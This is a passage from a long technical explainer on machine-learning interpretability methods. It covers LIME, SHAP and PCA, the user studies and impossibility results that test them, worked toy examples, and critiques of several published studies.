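In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. In 68% of their responses, they judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement and had KernelSHAP as an option, they chose it 66.7% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave for their choices concerned a method's theory or publication date, and almost a third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Neither kind of reason shows that an explanation is faithful to the model, and choosing by intuition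 could hide the behaviour an analyst needs to find.

Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they resolved disagreements in their own work. Of the 14 who had met the problem, seven used personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method, and five had no clear answer. These 12 people are the 86% in the paper's summary. The other two suggested measuring fidelity or using similar metrics.

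*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This could help a developer who is still choosing a model, but it changes the model rather than showing which explanation of an existing model is right. Methods that agree could also share the same error.

Many disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, while LIME may replace several features at once. An analyst who only wants to know whether 5,000 less debt would reverse a refusal can make that one change and check the decision.

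That test is less suitable when changing one feature would normally change others. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that the field lacks agreement because it has neglected causal models, which describe how changing one thing affects another. In the bank's case, such a model might show how a pay rise would affect an applicant's debts, and the analyst could then test realistic combinations of changes. She needs a causal model of the applicants to know which form one of them would submit after a pay rise, but not to find out how the bank's model responds to a particular form.

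## Do LIME explanations help people find a model's mistakes?

A somewhat unstable explanation can still be useful if it leads someone to a fault in the model. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they tested whether its explanations could do this, using a text classifier that relied on accidental features of its data and an image classifier they had deliberately trained badly.

### Header words in newsgroup posts

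The text classifier sorted posts from two internet discussion groups, one on atheism and one on Christianity. It labelled 94% of unseen posts correctly, but LIME's explanations listed header words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. The unseen posts had the same kind of headers, so the accuracy score couldn't show that the classifier was relying on them.

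The researchers then tested the classifier on 819 web pages on each subject, and it got only 57.3% of them right. A second version, trained after they removed many of the unhelpful words, did worse on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone who chose between the two by newsgroup accuracy would have picked the version that did worse on the web pages.

The researchers then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose between the two classifiers. The participants knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. They saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for up to six posts, with up to six words in each explanation. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler method that removes influential words one at a time. The researchers chose the posts either at random or by "submodular pick",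 which looks for a few posts whose explanations cover many important words without repeating them. Each of the four combinations of explanation method and post selection method had 100 participants.

Participants were good at choosing the better classifier in all four conditions, and did best with LIME and submodular pick. No group saw the posts without explanations, so the experiment didn't measure how much the explanations helped. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still missed the problem.

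In another test, participants marked words that the classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without them. Ten people each did this in the first round. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of those 50, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose considerably, although the participants had never seen those pages, and the three rounds took just under 11 minutes. This is better evidence of practical value than a correct choice between two options, because the participants' edits improved the model.

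### Huskies, wolves and snow

For the image test, the researchers hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. They trained a logistic regression classifier on these photographs, using activations from an early layer of the Inception network as features. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

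The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had identified the snow or background.

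Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. That probably wouldn't account for all 13 additional students, but no comparison group looked twice without explanations, so the two effects can't be separated. The researchers had also made the problem easy to see, because there was only one flaw, it was visible in the photographs, and both mistakes pointed to it.

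Ribeiro and colleagues trained a small classifier to rely on snow, and Inception, a well-known network, only supplied its features. Later papers sometimes describe the result as a discovery about Inception itself. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), for example, cites it as showing that Inception-V3 relied on snow to identify wolves.

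### Predicting what a model will do

People who understand a model should be able to predict its output for a new input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether LIME and four other methods improve these predictions. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The study used two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

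In the "forward" test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the "counterfactual" test, they saw an input, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The researchers balanced the examples so that guessing the true label would not help.

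Before seeing explanations, the students averaged 71% accuracy on the income data and 63% on the reviews across all methods. The table shows how their accuracy changed with LIME.

| Results for LIME | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Income data, both tests | +11.3 | +2.4 to +20.1 |
| Film reviews, both tests | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 |
| Forward test, both datasets | +5.7 | −3.4 to +14.8 |
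| Counterfactual test, both datasets | +5.3 | −5.3 to +15.8 |

The income result was the only clear improvement among the ten combinations of method and dataset. Its p-value was 0.014, but if none of the methods worked, ten independent comparisons would still have about a 13% chance of producing at least one result this strong. The evidence that LIME helps with tabular data is therefore encouraging but not conclusive. The review result is too imprecise to rule out a useful improvement.

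One film review shows how a LIME explanation of text can fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The researchers replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the prediction became negative. LIME had given all three original words weights below 0.04, so the explanation gave no sign that changing them would matter. LIME for text measures the effect of deleting words, which is a poor guide to the effect of adding "devoid".

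The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME was among the highest rated on both datasets, but higher ratings did not clearly go with more accurate predictions by the students. User ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether LIME helps people.

Experienced users can also misjudge explanation tools. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two such tools to look for common problems in data and models, and surveyed 197. The study covered SHAP, which calculates Shapley values, and a kind of readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, but not LIME. Jude (2020), in a summary with the same title, reports that the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much.

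*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) compared 119 practitioners, some with access to interpretability tools and some without. Those with the tools spent a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited time and attention and settle for an answer that seems good enough. The figures are for interpretability tools in general, so they don't estimate the effect of LIME alone.

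### Flaws that nobody has named in advance

In the newsgroup and husky tests, participants could recognise the flaw as soon as they saw it. Ribeiro and colleagues also ran simulations in which a program played the user and automatically distrusted any of ten artificial features that appeared in an explanation. A real analyst may not know that a feature is suspicious, or may never see an input that contains it.

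Adebayo and colleagues studied this harder case by training image models to rely on one of three irrelevant signals: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to other images changed more than 85% of its predictions to the class associated with that signal, and as sound only if it changed less than 10%. The main experiments covered four gradient-based methods, a method that tests for concepts the user names, and one that finds influential training examples, but did not include LIME.

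The researchers compared each model's gradient maps for hand X-rays with the tag to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the flawed model's maps scored 0.65 and the sound model's scored 0.56, so the tag stood out almost as much when the model ignored it. LIME may be less prone to this false alarm, because a patch that never affects the output gets a coefficient close to zero if LIME uses enough altered copies of the image.

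Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible irrelevant signals.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
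|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient-based (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The numbers are median ratings. Only participants who were warned and saw named concepts rejected the flawed model. The researchers conclude that no method was effective without a warning, which is a little too strong. All three kinds of explanation lowered the unwarned participants' median rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these drops as statistically significant. The explanations made people less confident in the model but didn't lead them to reject it. With influential training examples, the sound model also got a 3, so those examples didn't help unwarned participants tell the two models apart.

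*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 paper on measuring how well explanations detect unknown signals, reaches a more positive conclusion about some methods. But a measurable difference between the explanations of flawed and sound models helps an analyst only if she can recognise it when examining only one model.

Part of the difficulty with LIME is that it can only switch off parts that an input contains, so its explanation of an X-ray without a tag can't highlight the tag. The analyst has to explain an X-ray that has one, and a small random sample can easily miss a rare tag. The word "Posting" was in 22% of the newsgroup posts, so six random posts would include it 77% of the time. If a tag appeared in 1% of X-rays, six random X-rays would include it only 6% of the time. Submodular pick can help only if the tag is in the larger set of inputs that LIME has already explained. A blurred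 background is even harder to find because no single patch isolates it, as with the sepia tint in an earlier example.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study what anyone can infer from feature attributions, the scores that explanation methods give to features. The user wants to know how a model's output changes when one feature moves a limited distance from its current value. For example, does the output rise or fall? She has to decide between two such behaviours using only the attributions for the current input. The theorem has four premises:

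- The method is complete: its attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over a baseline, which is a chosen set or distribution of reference inputs.
- The method is linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about.
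- The possible models include those that follow either behaviour inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these premises, no rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing. If the default assumption is "rising", the rule's specificity is the lowest probability, across all rising models, that it accepts that assumption. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, across all falling models, that it rejects the assumption. By the theorem, specificity can't exceed 1 minus sensitivity, a limit that random guessing already reaches.

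The proof uses models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution. In the bank example, the applicant earns 40,000, the baseline is split equally between incomes of 20,000 and 60,000, and the two models use only income.

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 35,000 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 40,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 45,000 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 60,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

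Straight lines join these values. Both models have an average baseline output of 0.30, so any complete method gives income an attribution of 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. But a small pay rise helps the applicant under model A and hurts him under model B.

The theorem covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients but not LIME, whose coefficients don't have to add up to the difference from a baseline. LIME can still fail to distinguish the two models. If it put incomes from 35,000 to 45,000 in one bin and drew incomes evenly between 20,000 and 60,000, its coefficient would be about 0.10 for both. A version without bins that sampled only near 40,000 would tell them apart.

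The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions usually mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions for neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether the attributions could be used to tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and two gradient methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. They sampled LIME's altered copies close to the input and treated single pixels as features, so these results don't directly apply to LIME's default versions, which use bins and superpixels.

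All the tested methods can still recover the behaviour of a linear model, and a gradient can identify the effect of a small enough change. The user can also query the model directly. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and the user wants to detect a change of at least 0.01 in the output when the feature moves by up to 0.05. According to a formula in the paper, testing n random values detects it with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 92% for five values. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 queries for a similar guarantee, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features.

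*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. To address this, it scores groups of features instead of individual ones.

### Drawing conclusions about data

Some researchers use explanations to study the world instead of the model. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) found 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. In 42% of them, the authors drew conclusions about the data, such as which factors make hotel guests satisfied.

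Ragodos and colleagues tested whether SHAP and LIME recover features' true effects, using simulated data in which the outcome was a known linear function of the features. They checked whether the explanations gave the correct signs, ranked the features correctly by importance and identified the most important ones. Both methods typically failed, even on the signs and even when the model predicted well and the features were independent. Results got worse as the number of features increased.

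One reason, for SHAP, is that readers can misread the sign of a Shapley value. The bank's linear model adds 0.04 to the score for each thousand of income. If the average income is 45,000, an applicant who earns 30,000 gets a Shapley value of 0.04 × (30 − 45) = −0.6 for income. The value is negative because his income is below average, but a reader could think it means that higher incomes lower the score. Dividing −0.6 by the difference from the average, −15 thousand, gives the correct effect of 0.04 per thousand.

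LIME's bins can cause a similar error, as an earlier example showed, but the researchers had turned them off. Changing some of LIME's other settings or averaging the explanations of several accurate models improved the results, but neither removed the problem. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses about the data, then testing those hypotheses by other means.

### Regions outside the lungs

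*Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (Poudel and Veksler, 2026) used LIME to compare three networks that detect lung cancer in CT scans, with accuracies of 98.61%, 97.91% and 93.75%. LIME mostly highlighted patches inside the lungs when the networks were right, and mostly the chest wall or the background when they were wrong. Poudel and Veksler conclude that the errors occurred because the networks relied on the wrong parts of the image.

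The pattern rests on very few errors. The paper doesn't give their number, but the accuracies fit 2, 3 and 9 mistakes out of 144 images. If the test set was instead 119 scans, a tenth of the original dataset, there would still be only about a dozen mistakes in total. The pattern might also arise if no patch had much effect on a prediction. The highest-ranked patches would then be partly random, and many would fall outside the lungs because much of the image does.

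The second finding is that the networks' predictions had correlations of about 0.99, while their LIME explanations had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.25. Pooling the two classes raises the correlations between predictions, as it did for the language models compared earlier. The correlations between explanations need a baseline, because LIME can give different explanations when it is run twice on the same network. If two such runs had a correlation of 0.5, two networks that relied on the same regions would also have a correlation of only about 0.5. Poudel and Veksler used the same patches for all three networks, which removes one source of disagreement, but they report no repeated runs.

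The study therefore shows that some highlighted regions look suspicious, but not that the networks made predictions for the wrong reasons. Although its title refers to right predictions, the suspicious regions appeared mainly in the wrong ones. A more direct test would change only the area outside the lungs, for example by replacing it with the same area from another patient's scan, and record how often the prediction changed. If correct predictions often changed, the networks would be relying on something other than the lungs. If they rarely did, the highlighted regions would be weak evidence of a fault.

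## What happens when PCA and LIME are applied to the same model?

PCA and LIME can give very different pictures of the same model. Three models small enough to work out by hand show why. In each case, the analyst runs PCA on the model's inputs and also runs a simple version of LIME that has no bins or ridge penalty and weights every altered copy of the input equally.

### A large variance on an unused input

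Suppose a model has two uncorrelated inputs with variances of 100 and 1, and its output is the second input. PCA's first component is the first input, which accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the variance. LIME's coefficients are (0, 1), because the output doesn't depend on the first input and rises by 1 for each unit of the second. Keeping only the first component would lose 1% of the variance in the inputs but all of the variance in the output.

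Standardising the inputs wouldn't lead PCA to the second one, because each component would then explain 50%.

LIME's coefficients can mislead in the opposite way. If the output were the second input plus 0.1 times the first, the coefficients would be (0.1, 1), and the first input would look unimportant. But the first input has a variance of 100, so it contributes 0.1² × 100 = 1 to the output's variance, as much as the second input does. An analyst needs the variances as well as the coefficients to see this.

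### Two identical inputs

Next, suppose the two inputs are always equal, as when a bank stores each applicant's income in two columns. Model A returns the first column, and model B returns the average of both.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | In the data? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | No | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | No | −1 | 0 |

If each input has a variance of 1, the covariance matrix is [[1, 1], [1, 1]], with eigenvalues 2 and 0. PCA merges the columns into one component, (1, 1)/√2, which explains all the variance. This result is the same for both models, which also give the same output for every real applicant.

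LIME distinguishes the two models. With the four rows of the table as its copies, it gives coefficients of (1, 0) for model A and (0.5, 0.5) for model B. The difference comes entirely from the last two rows, which never occur. LIME's default version for tabular data also uses such inputs because, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out, its copies preserve none of the correlations in the training data.

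If LIME used only the two real rows, any pair of coefficients that adds up to 1 would fit perfectly, including (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2). With a small ridge penalty, LIME would return (0.5, 0.5) for both models because that pair has the smallest sum of squares. These coefficients are correct for model B, but they give weight to a column that model A doesn't use. The error matters if the columns could differ, for example because a clerk updates only one of them.

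Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) discuss the same choice for Shapley values in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* One version breaks the correlations between features, as LIME does, and would give model A's first column all the credit. The other preserves the correlations and would split the credit equally for both models. Chen and colleagues argue that the first version suits a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know what the bank's model responds to, and the second suits a biologist, who wants to know which genes affect a disease.

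They tested the first claim with a logistic regression model trained on real loans. For each applicant, they replaced the highest-ranked features with their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when features were ranked by the version that breaks correlations. But this result was guaranteed, because in a linear model that version's value for a feature is exactly the change in log-odds from replacing the feature with its average.

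The more informative experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The researchers trained a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, much as model A picks one column. The version that preserves correlations found more of the 40 genes than the version that breaks them. Training a model that, like model B, spreads its weights over correlated genes also helped, even with the version that breaks correlations.

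### An exclusive-or

The third model has two independent inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Each input has a variance of 0.25 and their covariance is zero, so every direction explains 50% of the variance and PCA cannot rank them.

LIME does no better when the altered copies have equal weights. The average output is 0.5 whether the first input is 0 or 1, so that input's coefficient is zero, and the same is true of the second input. Each input's opposite effects cancel, as they nearly did for "bad" in "not bad". A model that always returned 0.5 would have the same coefficients. The analyst can tell the two models apart by looking at the outputs for the altered copies, which vary between 0 and 1 in the first model even though the surrogate always predicts 0.5.

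A narrower kernel can improve LIME's explanation. Suppose LIME explains the input (1, 1), with weights of 1 for the original, 0.5 for each copy with one input changed and 0.1 for the copy with both changed. The coefficients are then −0.6 each, which correctly shows that keeping either input at 1 tends to lower the output. PCA can also do better on a hidden layer than on the inputs. In the earlier example with an "or" unit and an "and" unit, the second component matched the model's answer.

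### An input that cancels noise

A model can also use an input that has no relationship to what it predicts. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) study such inputs, which statisticians call suppressors, in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. For example, a model could calculate the weight of the food in a dish by subtracting the weight of the empty dish from the weight of the dish with food in it. The empty dish's weight is unrelated to the amount of food, but the model can't do the subtraction without it.

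Suppose a model calculates the weight of food by subtracting the weight of the dish from the total weight. If food weight has a variance of 1 and dish weight has a variance of 4, and the two are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix of the model's inputs (total weight and dish weight) is [[5, 4], [4, 4]]. The first principal component, about (0.75, 0.66), explains 95% of the variance in the inputs and mostly separates heavy dishes from light ones, but it accounts for only 7% of the variance in the model's output. LIME's coefficients are (1, −1), which describe the model exactly.

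Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, so they object to explanations like (1, −1). *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that LIME, SHAP and several other methods failed to reject suppressors as unimportant in a simulation. But LIME is right by the definition of faithfulness used so far, because the model does use the dish's weight. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that heavier dishes contain less food. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how often suppressors affect explanations in practice.

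One remedy, which Wilming and colleagues credit to a 2014 paper by Haufe and others, combines the information that PCA and LIME use by multiplying the covariance matrix by the model's weights. The result is the covariance of each input with the output. For the scale, this is (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0), so the dish gets a score of zero. Models A and B both give (1, 1), so the calculation shows which inputs covary with the output but not which ones the model uses.

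### Correlated inputs in medical data

Real inputs are rarely identical, but many are correlated. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four kinds of model to tell whether people had had a heart attack. They used ten variables, most of them correlated, for 1,500 people from UK Biobank, a large health database. The models had similar accuracy.

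The researchers first ranked the variables with SHAP. Body mass index ranked third in the gradient-boosting model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It ranked seventh in the support vector machine and last in the decision tree and logistic regression. The researchers also report that the top three variables were the same in all four models, which can't be right if body mass index was third in one and last in two others.

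They then used LIME to explain the four models' predictions for one person.

| Variable | Evidence for a heart attack | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol consumption | Logistic regression, support vector machine | Decision tree, gradient boosting |
| Body mass index | Gradient boosting | The other three models |
| Local deprivation | Gradient boosting | The other three models |

Salih and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME are strongly affected by the choice of model and by correlations between features. The effect of model choice is real but isn't necessarily a fault, because the four models are different functions and a faithful explanation should differ when the models do. Showing the effect of correlation would require a comparison that the study doesn't contain, such as the same models trained on uncorrelated variables. The LIME results also come from one person, so random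 variation between runs could explain some of the changes in sign.

Their other case study, which used only SHAP, examined the satisfaction of 500 airline passengers. Two models ranked travel class first, one in-flight wifi and one online boarding. To account for correlations, the researchers applied a method that repeatedly removes the top feature, retrains the model and builds a new ranking from the changes. In the gradient-boosting model, ease of online booking moved from 15th to fifth.

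This new ranking no longer describes only the original model. If an analyst removed the first column and retrained model A, the new model would have to use the second column. The analyst would learn that the second column could replace the first, even though the original model does not use it.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that the problem remains even when the analyst uses only one kind of model. Suppose one training run produces a model that uses the first of two identical columns, and another produces a model that uses the second. A faithful ranking must put a different column first for each model, so it can't stay the same after retraining unless it allows ties. The argument is sound for this simple case. Their broader claim, that SHAP rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets, comes from a preprint by independent researchers and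 needs confirmation.

Their solution is to average the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models, which gives interchangeable features roughly equal scores. That suits someone studying the data, but a rejected applicant needs an explanation of the one model the bank used.

Agreement between LIME and SHAP wouldn't show that their explanations are correct, because the same problem can affect both, as it can with images. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) reports that their rankings stayed closely aligned as the correlation between features grew.

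### Running LIME on component scores

Some analysts combine the methods by running LIME on PCA scores. This is the natural choice when the model takes those scores as its inputs. Many models do, because PCA reduces the number of inputs and removes the correlations between them.

Changing one score at a time also avoids some unrealistic copies. For the two identical columns, changing the only component that varies moves both columns together, so their values stay equal in every copy. But LIME then gives that component a coefficient of 0.707 for both model A and model B, so the explanation no longer shows how the models differ.

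A component can also show the combined effect of a group of features. If a model averages ten nearly identical measurements, raising one of them by 1 changes the output by only 0.1, while raising all ten changes it by 1. *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models* (2021) reports that individual image-texture features consistently had low importance, but the first two components of those features ranked very highly. The study measured importance by shuffling values instead of using LIME, but the reasoning is the same.

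### Translating a coefficient back

An explanation in terms of principal components is hard to read because a component mixes variables with different units, and each variable's contribution is spread over several components (Salih, 2024, *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine*).

Suppose income and debt are standardised and positively correlated, and a model's output is minus the debt. The principal components are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. LIME gives the component scores coefficients of −0.707 and 0.707, so the model seems to depend equally on two mixtures of income and debt. To convert these into coefficients for income and debt, the analyst multiplies each one by its component's loadings and adds the results for each variable.

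| | From component 1 | From component 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Debt | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The totals are correct only because income's two contributions cancel. If LIME reported just one component, or if the analyst ignored the signs and divided each component's importance between its variables, income would get half the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

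A plain linear surrogate's coefficients translate exactly from components back to the original features, because a model trained on a few components can't respond to the discarded ones. Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization*, are too pessimistic about this case when they say that the translation is only approximate because PCA discards some of the variance. LIME's default bins cause a more serious problem. A coefficient for "component 1 is above 1.2" describes a range of a weighted sum, and many combinations of income and debt can produce a value in that range.

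Nguyen and colleagues propose making PCA the first layer of the network, so that LIME can work on the original variables. An analyst can get the same benefit without a new network by letting LIME alter the original variables, converting each altered copy into PCA scores, and passing those scores to the existing model. LIME then treats PCA and the model as one function. The drawback is that LIME again changes correlated variables separately.

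### What the published studies checked

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Locally Interpretable One-Class Anomaly Detection for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, ran LIME on a public dataset of 284,807 card transactions. To protect customers, the dataset's publishers replaced most of the original variables with 28 principal component scores, V1 to V28. Without the loadings, nobody can translate a LIME coefficient for one of these scores back into the original variables. *Credit card fraud detection* (2022), which uses the same data, says that the scores have no recoverable meaning.

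Wu and Wang's system includes an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce genuine transactions and should reproduce fraudulent ones poorly. They used LIME to explain one fraudulent transaction and found that V1 had the most influence on the autoencoder's error. They took this to mean that raising V1 from −16.60 to −2.73 would reduce the error from 156.35 to 132.43. Running the autoencoder on the altered transaction would test this directly. The value −2.73 is probably the edge of a LIME bin, and a coefficient based on bins doesn't predict the effect of changing V1 from one specific value to another.

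They also drew LIME's samples from a test set that was half fraudulent, while fraud makes up only 0.17% of the full data. Components are uncorrelated only in the data used to compute them. If fraudulent transactions differ from genuine ones on several components, those components will be correlated in the balanced set, so this study may have lost the main advantage of using scores. The researchers wanted explanations that could support official reports in court, but a court would learn very little from "V1 was low".

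*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) uses logical rules as the surrogate instead of LIME's linear model, and tries two ways of keeping the original features in the explanation. One fits the rules to component scores and then maps each component back to a few features. The other uses the loadings to select about 5% of the features before fitting the rules. The second way needs no mapping back, but it selects features by their contribution to the variance, so in the first example above it could keep the input with a variance of 100 and drop the only one the model used.

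In *Local Explanation of Dimensionality Reduction*, Bardos, Mollas and colleagues (2022) reduced ten variables about diabetes patients to eight components and trained a linear model on the component scores. For one patient, they calculated each component's contribution to the prediction and set out to convert these into contributions from the original variables. But the list they printed for the ten variables has only eight numbers, identical to the component contributions. They seem to have mistaken the fourth component, with a contribution of −65.04, for the fourth variable.

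To check the result, the researchers changed the fourth variable to its mean and correctly predicted that the output would rise, but they did not check the size of the change. Doing so would have exposed the error, because the output rose only from 140.03 to 146.86, about a tenth of what a contribution of −65.04 implies. Their published loadings and coefficients give the fourth variable a coefficient of about 53, so a change of 0.123 should raise the output by about 6.5, close to the 6.83 they observed. By the same calculation, changing the fifth variable to its mean would raise the output by roughly 15, so the fourth was not the most important.
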